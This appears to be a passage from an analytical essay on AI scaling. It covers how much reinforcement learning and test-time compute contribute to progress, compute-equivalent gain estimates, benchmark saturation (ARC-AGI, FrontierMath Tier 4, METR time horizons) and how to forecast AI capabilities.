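The returns to test-time compute also vary more than Ord's figure of 30 points per tenfold increase suggests. He notes that some combinations of model and benchmark level off early. The rates were much lower for repeated sampling on software bugs (about 16 points) and for o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 (about five points).

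### Did reasoning training slow down?

In 2025, Epoch AI forecast that the compute used for reasoning training would catch up with that of the largest training runs within about a year. It estimated that R1's reinforcement learning used 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while the largest runs used more than 10^26, or more than 160 times as much. If reasoning compute grew tenfold every three to five months, the gap would close in 7 to 11 months, and growth would then slow to about fourfold a year. Epoch AI added that progress in reasoning "may slow down after this point as well," though better data and algorithms might keep it going.

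A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company had quickly scaled reinforcement learning to about as much compute as pretraining. Other companies also increased their spending. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis described the major labs as "laser focused" on scaling compute for reinforcement learning. In the November 2026 talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) compared the resources needed for complete post-training at the frontier to those that had put pretraining out of most researchers' reach by early 2023.

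The early pace, a tenfold increase every four months, could not have lasted. From R1's level in January 2025, it would have led to 6 × 10^28 FLOP by September 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, Anthropic's chief science officer said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training. Growth in compute at Anthropic must therefore have slowed well before it reached such levels.

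The forecast included the caveat that experiments might use much more compute than the training runs themselves. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a 2026 analysis that includes the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, supports this. It also assumes that reinforcement learning uses only 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. At those rates, a FLOP of reinforcement learning would cost roughly twice as much as a FLOP of pretraining, so a company could reach its spending limit before the two stages used equal compute.

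The possible slowdown in AI progress has not happened. GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis two months later. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) thinks test-time scaling, mainly through long chains of thought, has probably sped up progress overall.

Tillman also writes that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they used on any single task during training. The earlier forecasts did not include this recent change. A company with such a model can get better results from longer runs at test time without first training it on equally long runs. Tillman expects larger teams of agents and better management of long contexts to extend the effect. Companies publish too little about their training to show how much of 2026's progress came from this effect, from better training recipes or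 from new base models.

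## How much pretraining compute are the new techniques worth?

Outsiders can estimate how much pretraining the new techniques replaced in the early reasoning models. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI gave a central estimate that GPT-4o would have needed about ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain.

### From a score to an amount of compute

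Ho and Berg's method has three steps:

1. Take a family of models without reasoning training, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates their pretraining compute to their scores on a benchmark.
2. Find where the curve reaches the reasoning model's score, and read off the compute.
3. Divide by the compute that went into the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart.

Suppose an ordinary model scores 50 percent, and each tenfold increase in pretraining compute triples its odds of a right answer. Its score then rises to 75 percent at ten times the compute and 90 percent at 100 times. If reasoning training lifts the original model to 75 percent, the compute-equivalent gain is 10.

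On the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was about 9. Ho and Berg also used two math benchmarks and compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value around 10, and the OpenAI estimates were broadly similar. Other model families lacked the necessary data. For example, there were too few DeepSeek, Qwen and Grok models to fit a curve, and nobody outside Google had good compute figures for Gemini.

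The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than their counterparts. Getting the same improvement without reasoning training would have taken ten times as much compute, so by the matching test, reasoning training was a substantial new method.

Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning was plausibly a bigger innovation than the Transformer or the mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of a network for each token. They are probably right about the mixture of experts, whose gain Gundlach and colleagues estimate at about a factor of 2. Their claim about the Transformer is more doubtful. Gundlach and colleagues estimate its advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold with 2017's compute, and the earlier estimates they cite range from 20 to 60. The comparison is loose because those figures are based on loss, while Ho and Berg's are based on benchmark scores, but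 it doesn't suggest that reasoning was the bigger innovation.

### Training or thinking time?

Ho and Berg arrived at their roughly even split between training and thinking time by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. If the split were exactly even, a model with a 10-fold gain with thinking on would have a 3.2-fold gain with it off, because 3.2 times 3.2 is about 10. As Ord objected, part of the half credited to training came from longer answers.

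The split also assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Anthropic has since released data that fit this assumption. Jared Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that reinforcement learning does not affect them. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on Kaplan's post, lists nearly equal losses for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The three models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall capability. Similar losses don't prove that the models shared a base model, but they make it unlikely that much better pretraining explains the difference in scores.

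The same report gives figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

These numbers allow a rough check on Ho and Berg. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o with better pretraining, and o1 gained 15.5 with no change in loss. Suppose GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute and the index rises steadily with the logarithm of compute. Then o1's gain was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about 35, and o3's by about 160. If GPT-4.5 also had a better pretraining recipe, compute alone accounted for less than 10 points, and both multiples should be higher.

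### Where the number loses its meaning

The estimate works best where the old curve is steep. Near the top, a small difference in score corresponds to a huge difference in compute, as the made-up curve from the earlier example shows:

| Reasoning model's score | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain if the score is off by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 10 | 8 to 13 |
| 90% | 100 | 65 to 170 |
| 97% | 1,460 | 480 to 15,000 |

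If the old curve levels off below the reasoning model's score, no amount of pretraining compute would reach that score, and the gain is infinite. Researchers usually can't tell whether this happens, because they have no models large enough to show where the curve levels off.

The same problem arises when the curve has hardly begun to rise. On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-4o scored 5 percent, GPT-4.5 about 10 percent and o3-preview 75.7 percent. Suppose again that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. An S-shaped curve through the first two scores then implies that o3-preview's gain over GPT-4o was worth a factor of 290,000 in pretraining compute. If GPT-4.5 had scored 11 percent, the factor would be 60,000, and if it had scored 9 percent, about 3 million. The result shows only that pretraining was a very poor way to improve on these puzzles.

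Ho and Berg acknowledge that a very large gain can describe a "purely fictional hypothetical," because there isn't enough text for a training run many orders of magnitude larger than xAI's Grok 4 run. Developers could add synthetic data, but that would probably change the curve. A gain of 9 over GPT-4o is easier to interpret because it describes a run that a company could attempt.

Ho and Berg list other weaknesses. They had few data points, and some models may have seen the benchmark questions in training. The ordinary models that define the curve also improved in other ways as they grew. The fit attributes all of that improvement to compute, so it overestimates how effective pretraining was and probably underestimates the gain from reasoning.

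Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. We therefore can't use a factor measured against GPT-4o to estimate how much reasoning training adds to a 2026 base model.

A single factor also doesn't describe what happened after o1. A one-time tenfold gain would make a capability index jump once and then rise at its old pace. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist wrote in late 2026 that OpenAI's pace on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in 2024 and stayed there, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. He suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and that Anthropic adopted it later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help with its research.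 If nostalgebraist is right, the new training sped up progress for years, which a before-and-after comparison of two models would miss.

### The cost of answering

The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute, but reasoning models also use much more compute for each answer. To see when this matters, let T be the compute used to train an ordinary model and S the compute it would use to answer every question it ever receives.

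- An old-style model with ten times the training compute would be about 3.2 times as large, if its size and its training text grew equally. Each token would cost 3.2 times as much, so the total would be 10T + 3.2S.
- A reasoning model with 20 percent more training compute that writes 30 times as many tokens would need 1.2T + 30S.

The reasoning model uses less total compute only if S is less than about a third of T. For a chatbot that answers billions of simple questions, the larger model could be the better choice if its developer had enough text to train it. Developers of a reasoning model can also save compute by limiting its reasoning to hard questions.

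A measure based on price includes the cost of answering. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, since it also reflects cheaper chips, better software and smaller models that learned from larger ones.

### Why the credit can't be divided

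Even with perfect data, dividing the credit between method and compute would require an arbitrary choice. Consider a made-up benchmark on which a new method and more compute each help only a little alone:

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 10% | 15% |
| New method | 15% | 60% |

Together, the method and compute add 50 points, 40 of which appear only when both are present. If we add compute first, we credit it with 5 points and the method with 45, or 90 percent of the gain. If we add the method first, we credit it with 5 points, or 10 percent, and compute with the rest. Averaging the two orders gives each half the credit, but this only splits those 40 points evenly.

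Ho and Berg measured reasoning training on models that were already large, so their procedure adds compute first, which in this example favors the method. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, Ho shares Noam Brown's doubt that reasoning training would have helped a model as small as GPT-2. If researchers had tried it when models were that small, they would have recorded a gain close to 1 and later credited growth in compute for making it useful.

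The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic emphasize different parts of such a table. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that other techniques are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pretraining. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, far below o3's 0.902. Anthropic's Kaplan replies that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, since o1 is much more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss. Both can be right if reasoning training adds more capability to a better base model.

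### Gains that grow with compute

An innovation is scale-dependent if its benefit grows with the compute available. Gundlach and colleagues write its compute-equivalent gain as a function of compute, f(C), where the new recipe with compute C / f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If f(C) is constant, one number describes the gain.

To measure f(C) for the Transformer, the team trained small LSTMs and Transformers, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. They assumed a loss floor of 1.9 and fitted these curves:

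- LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

By these curves, an LSTM would need about 15 times the compute to match a Transformer trained with 10^16 FLOP, which is within the range of the experiments. To match a Transformer trained with 10^22 FLOP, it would need roughly 3,000 times the compute.

Yet the Transformer's lead in loss is about 0.56 at both scales. Lowering the loss by a given amount takes far more compute when the loss is already low, so a constant lead in loss becomes a rapidly growing lead in compute. A method and compute can therefore seem to reinforce each other when the lead is measured in compute, but not when it is measured in loss.

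An earlier study by Ho and others had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a factor of 3,360 at 2023's scale:

| Change | Factor |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |

The second change corrected the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues to put most additional compute into larger models. Later work found that model size and data should grow equally, and that following the earlier advice wasted more compute as budgets grew. Together, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the benefit of each depends on the compute budget. With a budget of only 10^16 FLOP, all the algorithmic progress might improve efficiency by a factor of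 about 20, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

These totals are uncertain. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues gave 6,930 instead of 3,360. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 percent smaller or larger, and the curves still matched at 10^16 FLOP, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Ho finds the result plausible but objects that it extrapolates "heroically" over about five orders of magnitude. He also thinks better data explains much of the progress, because models improved during the previous year without much growth in training compute.

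Anthropic's recent statements are consistent with that last point. 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish also clarified that the figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of 2026's Claude models includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic has not said how much each change contributed.

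Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply either. When Gundlach and colleagues measured components one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7, but the gain from combining them was only 7.9. Multiplying Ho and Berg's factor of 10 by estimates for other techniques could overstate the total in the same way.

### The choice of baseline

If gains grow with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on what we compare a model with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that trains the same type of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, increasing only the compute. Compared with LSTMs, its algorithmic efficiency appears to improve by 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with compute. Compared with ordinary Transformers, its advantage stays at a factor of 2, so the rate of improvement is zero.

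Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through two ways a company could measure a year of progress. He wants to know whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more chips, so he needs to separate better algorithms from growing compute. In his made-up example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms:

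| Budget for the 2026 algorithms | Compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match them | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP (2026 scale) | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 |
| 10^25 FLOP (2025 scale) | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 |

Davidson guesses that companies measure progress at the new scale. This is the natural choice, but the result includes some benefit from the additional compute. The chess experiments on old and new hardware involved a similar choice. In Davidson's example, the choice makes little difference because compute only tripled. He thinks companies probably compare algorithms every few months, so the bias should be small in their figures. It could be much larger in studies that compare today's models with the LSTMs of 2012. His argument depends on this guess about measurement, and he asks companies to publish the data needed to check it.

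By the same logic, Ho and Berg's estimate applies only to reasoning training at about GPT-4o's scale. They had no reasoning version of GPT-3 or of a model 100 times larger than GPT-4o, so they could not tell whether the gain grows with compute.

### Does reasoning training count as efficiency?

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that a compute multiplier is the right way to describe reasoning training. He sorts improvements in language models into five categories. He estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018. He puts reinforcement learning with checkable rewards in a separate category, along with image handling and tool use, and considers these changes important but "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency.'"

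A commenter replied that they can be quantified, because a small model with reasoning training can match a larger one without it. This is how Ho and Berg arrived at their factor of 10. Ho also counts reasoning models as software progress, which he defines as needing less training compute for the same capability.

Byrnes answered that he was not trying to play down reinforcement learning, only asking whether it could explain two well-known efficiency claims: Epoch AI's finding that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, and Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain each year. He thinks it can't, because Epoch AI measured performance by how well models predict text, and Amodei's essay discusses reasoning training separately, as a new paradigm. The commenter agreed about Amodei but still thought much of the new paradigm counted as algorithmic progress.

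Byrnes is right about those two claims. Measured by pretraining loss, o1's reasoning training has a compute-equivalent gain of 1, since o1 and GPT-4o have the same loss. But loss is a poor guide to what reasoning models can do, and forecasts of benchmark scores have to account for reasoning training somehow. On benchmarks where ordinary models were still improving with scale, such as GPQA, it makes sense to say that reasoning training saved a certain amount of compute.

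The commenter also said that reasoning training made advanced math possible when it had been "far out of reach" for older models. That is a good reason to value the technique, but it doesn't show a gain in efficiency, because a compute saving has to be measured against something the old recipe could have done. Where more pretraining would hardly have helped, reporting the two models' scores is more informative than converting the difference into compute.

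## Do benchmarks fall to scaling?

A benchmark has fallen, or saturated, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer rank them. Many benchmarks have fallen since 2024, and both sides of the argument about reasoning models count this as evidence for their view. They can do so because "benchmarks fall to scaling" may mean any of three claims:

| What benchmarks fall to | What the claim predicts | What would refute it |
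|---|---|---|
| Narrow scaling | Ordinary models climb steadily to the top as pretraining compute grows | A benchmark where larger ordinary models stall and a different recipe succeeds |
| Broad scaling | The winning technique is general and improves with more compute | A benchmark where hand-built specialists stay ahead while general systems get more and more compute |
| Compute plus methods nobody has found yet | Every benchmark falls eventually | Nothing, unless the claim comes with a deadline |

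The claim about undiscovered methods is the safest and the least useful because it sets no deadline. Someone who made it about ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 would have been right five years later, but the claim would have been just as consistent with the puzzles having gone unsolved for 50 years.

Narrow scaling is easier to test, and ARC-AGI-1 is strong evidence against it. Before reasoning models arrived, years of larger pretraining runs raised scores by only a few points. But ARC could be a special case, so broader measures of progress are better evidence.

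### Did progress break from its trend?

If pretraining compute grows at a steady rate and nothing else matters, scores should follow a single trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether they did, using four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks
- the time horizon calculated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which is the length of software task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time
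- an index of performance on several math benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The slowest-growing was a single straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity in finite time. Another was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for ordinary models.

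A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. For the capabilities index, this method, called expanding-window validation, had four steps:

1. Fit all eight curves to the models released up to June 2024.
2. Use each curve to predict later scores, and measure its error over the next six months.
3. Add the next model to the data, fit the curves again and make new predictions.
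4. Repeat to the end of the data, then compare the average errors.

Progress had sped up on the first three measures, and separate lines for reasoning models and ordinary models predicted best overall. Reasoning models made a one-time jump, and their line rose two to three times as fast as the one for ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is better evidence that progress accelerated than that it followed two straight lines.

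In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. Pretraining alone probably doesn't explain the faster pace. If the index rises with the logarithm of pretraining compute, and the old pace came from compute growing 4.1-fold a year (the estimate for notable models), then 15 points a year would require compute to grow about 14-fold a year. o1 and o3 also outscored GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss.

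The April date is also five months before OpenAI announced o1, which suggests that break dates estimated from such fits are imprecise. The same analysis dated METR's acceleration, of about 40 percent, to October 2024.

WeirdML showed no break, and a single straight line predicted it best. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on conditions like WeirdML's, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The study also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break.

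Progress on WeirdML has been steady and fast. *WeirdML Time Horizons* converts the scores into human working time and finds that one curve fits the period from June 2023 to February 2026, with the time horizon doubling about every five months. The exact rate is uncertain because a language model estimated the human times. The curve also doesn't show that narrow scaling produced the progress, because the later models on it include reasoning models.

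### A new method or a new axis?

These charts plot ability against release date, so they can't show how much compute produced each gain. The shape of the break does give a hint. A one-time gain would only raise the line, while a new way to spend compute would make it steeper for as long as companies kept increasing that spending. Epoch AI found both a jump and a steeper slope, as we would expect from a new method that also created a new way to spend compute.

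But steady improvements in methods would also make the line steeper. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling of one reinforcement learning recipe by nine points just by using more precise arithmetic, and a series of such fixes would look like scaling on a chart of scores over time. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to vary method and compute independently.

Epoch AI also acknowledges that its division into reasoning and ordinary models isn't clear-cut. Within a few months, developers put more reinforcement learning into post-training, spent more compute on each answer and had models write out their reasoning. The study can't show which of these changes mattered most.

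METR found that AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarized in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI systems doing AI research. If so, faster progress in 2026 need not mean that anyone has found another technique as important as reasoning reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

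### Where reasoning hardly helped

In their August 2025 study, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI also compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts across Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks. Reasoning models showed essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks and gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the others.

Scores barely changed on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photo, and on a creative writing test by Lech Mazur. Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning training helps most where a computer can easily check the answer, which is hard to do for a story.

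Ease of checking explains the results on the writing test better than those on GeoBench. A program can instantly measure the distance between a guess and the true location, so GeoBench would be easy to use for reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg attribute the GeoBench results to weak image understanding and developers' lack of interest in the task. Answering correctly may also depend largely on recognizing a place, and a longer chain of thought can't supply knowledge the model doesn't have.

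There are exceptions in the other direction too. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images. On AidanBench, which tests creative, open-ended answers, o1 and several other reasoning models outscored GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model known for its writing and probably trained with more compute. Ho and Berg still think their explanation is roughly right, but they don't trust it to predict how much reasoning will help on a particular benchmark.

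The 10 percent figure probably makes reasoning look more widely useful than it is. Benchmark designers prefer questions with definite answers because they are easy to score, and reinforcement learning works best on such questions for the same reason. Broad scaling could therefore achieve high scores on nearly every benchmark and still help much less with ordinary work.

### FrontierMath's hardest tier

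Epoch AI built FrontierMath so that models would not saturate it as quickly as they had earlier math benchmarks. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and when it appeared in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2 percent of its problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, thought AI might not solve the hardest ones for several years.

In July 2025, Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes it as 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's website warned that AI might not solve some of them for decades, but the set lasted 14 months:

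| System | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected |

The launch score and the last three rows come from a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The report also says that Astra solved the one problem no AI had solved before. The problem's author, Jay Pantone, said earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own. Every Tier 4 problem now has at least one correct AI solution, but those solutions came from many models over more than a year, so Astra's 97.6 percent is the better measure of what one system can do.

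Part of the rise from 38 to 83 percent may come from corrections to the problems. OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it had expected, and Epoch AI then audited the benchmark independently. Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. If the original answer key had been wrong for all 19, a perfect solver would have scored only 62 percent.

OpenAI's access to the problems is another possible concern. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and had the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 questions used in testing. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had kept private. If OpenAI had trained the model on the solutions, we would expect it to score higher on the 28. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance.

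Tier 4 is better evidence for broad scaling than ARC-AGI-1. Reasoning models already existed when Tier 4 came out, and no company has since announced a change as large as the one from GPT-4o to o1. The later gains on Tier 4 could plausibly have come from more compute and gradual improvements to a known method. Better pretraining probably helped too, since OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026 than in earlier years. An unpublished method may also have contributed, and only the companies could rule that out.

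### METR's longer tasks

METR's time horizon has no maximum score, though METR can run out of tasks that are long enough. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon as the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which a model has a 50 percent chance of success. METR pays skilled people to complete many of the tasks, times them, and estimates the time for the rest. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. By May 2026, METR had warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

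In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported results on a new set of harder tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. METR's original data showed a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so the older trend would have predicted only about seven hours by November 2026.

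The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so the ordinary models after it were improving in the range where longer tasks were only slightly harder. Measured by task difficulty, the acceleration that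 came with reasoning models was probably even larger than it appears on METR's chart.

METR's new report also includes tasks that require judgment, and models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Faisal, though, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

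The gap may be larger in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on the tasks that employees give AI inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated METR horizons from other benchmark scores. METR says its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, which usually depends on context and lacks an automatic score.

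The evidence for broad scaling is strong where a computer can check the result and much weaker elsewhere. Failures on judgment tasks don't refute the claim that scaling works broadly, since models are improving on them and developers have had less time to work out how to train for them. If models stopped improving on these tasks while compute kept growing, that would be a serious problem for the claim.

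### Forecasting with more than one axis

A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that developers will keep making progress in the same ways. Nobody could have fitted the second of Epoch AI's two lines in June 2024, because there were no public reasoning models. The study's best curve describes the break well, but forecasters could not have used it to predict the break before the first reasoning models appeared.

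Forecasters kept underestimating progress after reasoning models were well known. At one point, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4 percent chance that any system would score 90 percent or more by the end of 2026, and considered a score of 60 to 70 percent most likely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, an essay by a METR employee, describes forecasts for 2026 made on January 14 that already seemed "much too conservative" the next month.

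Extending the faster trend can instead produce a forecast that is too high, because the trend may include a one-time jump. Suppose an index rises 8 points a year until a new technique immediately adds 6 points and raises the yearly gain to 15. The index gains 21 points in the first year after the technique arrives, so a forecast of another 21 the next year would be 6 points too high. Gains from the new axis may also level off, as they did for reinforcement learning in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues.

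It's therefore better to forecast each axis separately, asking how much more developers can spend on pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and how much each increase would help. The forecast should also leave some chance that researchers will find another axis. That chance is hard to estimate from so few past cases, but assuming it was zero would have led to bad forecasts in 2024.

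### What should appear beside a score?

Because performance depends on several kinds of compute, a score means little without the conditions that produced it. o3-preview's two ARC-AGI-1 scores came from different numbers of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra's two best ARC-AGI-3 scores came from different harnesses. A useful report would give:

- the cost per problem, including failed attempts
- the number of answers the system generated, and how it chose among them
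- the harness, including its tools and memory
- any human help
- whether the developer had seen the problems or trained on similar ones

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom test AI systems on 68 research mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026. They cite Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce AI's successes on open problems but not its failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. In their benchmark, a system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help, using a published harness and at most $300 per problem. Astra solved 3 percent of the problems, and the other four systems solved none.

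AI may be able to solve more than 3 percent of such problems under other conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that an OpenAI system had already disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026. A mathematician guided the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it would not have met the benchmark's rule against human help. Testing the same systems at $30, $300 and $3,000 per problem would show whether spending more brings regular gains. If it does, the benchmark may fall without any new method.

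### Which kind of scaling should a benchmark resist?

Designers often want a benchmark that will last, but they should say what they expect it to withstand. To test resistance to narrow scaling, they can compare ordinary models trained with the same recipe but different amounts of compute. Larger models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years, but this was little indication of how well reasoning models would do.

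Resistance to broad scaling is harder to test. Designers would need to try many samples, long chains of thought and reinforcement learning on similar problems before releasing the benchmark. They could also limit some of these techniques, as WeirdML does by allowing five attempts. A limit makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the task itself harder for a system with a larger budget.

Benchmark designers can't test a benchmark against methods that don't exist yet. They can at most publish a forecast, such as "we expect no system to score above 50 percent at $100 per problem before 2029," and see whether it holds.

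The benchmarks with the lowest scores won't necessarily last longest. FrontierMath Erdős is extremely hard, but Lean can reliably check every attempted proof, so developers can use both search and reinforcement learning on problems like these. Designing a useful evaluation for METR may take much less mathematical skill, but an expert has to judge each attempt. With more compute, a model can propose thousands of evaluations without any indication of which one METR's researchers would want to use.
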